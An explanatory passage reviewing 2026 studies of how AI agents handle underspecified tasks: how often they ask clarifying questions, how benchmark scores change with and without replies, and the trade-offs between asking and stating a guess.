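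The scoring also penalizes agents that ask questions. Nobody replied to them, so an agent that stopped to ask what the goal was would usually fail. To estimate what replies would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the fully specified task. This raised the success rate from 13% to 37% when goals were missing, but only from 0% to 3% when constraints were missing. The smaller gain implies that agents asked in only about one in twenty of the runs with missing constraints, which makes sense if they had no reason to suspect that a constraint existed. Agents also asked more often with one harness (27% of underspecified runs) than with the other three (9% to 11%).

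In an earlier study, *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let agents ask a simulated user questions and get replies. They removed information from existing agent tasks to make 285 underspecified versions. On 100 tool-use tasks, the share that Claude Opus 4.5 solved at least once in three attempts rose from 47% to 78% when it could ask questions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but Sonnet asked only about half as many questions. They also found that vague wording such as "the file" could be harder for agents than leaving the detail out, because agents made confident wrong assumptions instead of noticing a gap. *AM-BENCH* shows the opposite in its raw scores, but in its estimates with replies, agents do better with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one.

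The reply also has to come early enough to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave agents the missing information at set points during a task. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned the goal succeeded 40% of the time. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but learning it halfway through raised it only to 44%. The benefit of learning a missing input, such as which file to use, declined more gradually. When agents could decide whether and when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through and Sonnet 50%. But these sessions used different tasks, on which the timing of goal information made no clear difference, so they don't show that asking late hurt these agents.

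### The case for guessing

If nine in ten people who ask about a title mean the film, a model that always asks which one they mean will question nine of them unnecessarily. Pu and colleagues note that asking interrupts the user and delays the work, and that too many questions make people trust the agent less. Some of the gaps they created were harmless because agents reliably worked out the missing information.

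Asking more questions also brings diminishing returns. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was busy and should not be disturbed over minor details, it asked 124 questions in 300 attempts, and its progress score was 16.7 points higher than when it had nobody to ask. When they told it that the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and the gain was 25.6 points. The first 124 questions added about 0.13 points each, and the other 142 added about 0.06 each. An agent that knows how much its user values their time can stop before asking the less useful questions.

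Answering clarifying questions may also make people less careful. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study with 180 participants, people who had answered clarifying questions asked for changes in 40% of trials, compared with 54% for people who hadn't. The responses may have suited them better, but they also noticed fewer errors and agreed with 66% of the paragraphs that contained one, compared with 57% for the other group. With 180 faulty responses in each group, the nine-point difference in agreement could be due to chance.

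The main argument against silent guessing is that it gives the same people wrong answers each time. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* reports that models default to the most prominent reading, such as the American version of something over the British one, or a film over a radio programme. A British user who asks about British programmes will therefore get the wrong answer far more often than the average user.

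An assistant can deal with much of this by stating its guess. This adds only a clause for the user who wanted the usual reading, and it lets anyone who wanted something else see what went wrong. The models that Xu and colleagues tested did this reliably, stating a reading that matched the query they had written 99% to 100% of the time. If an action can't be undone, the assistant has to state its guess before acting and wait for a reply, as it would after asking a question.
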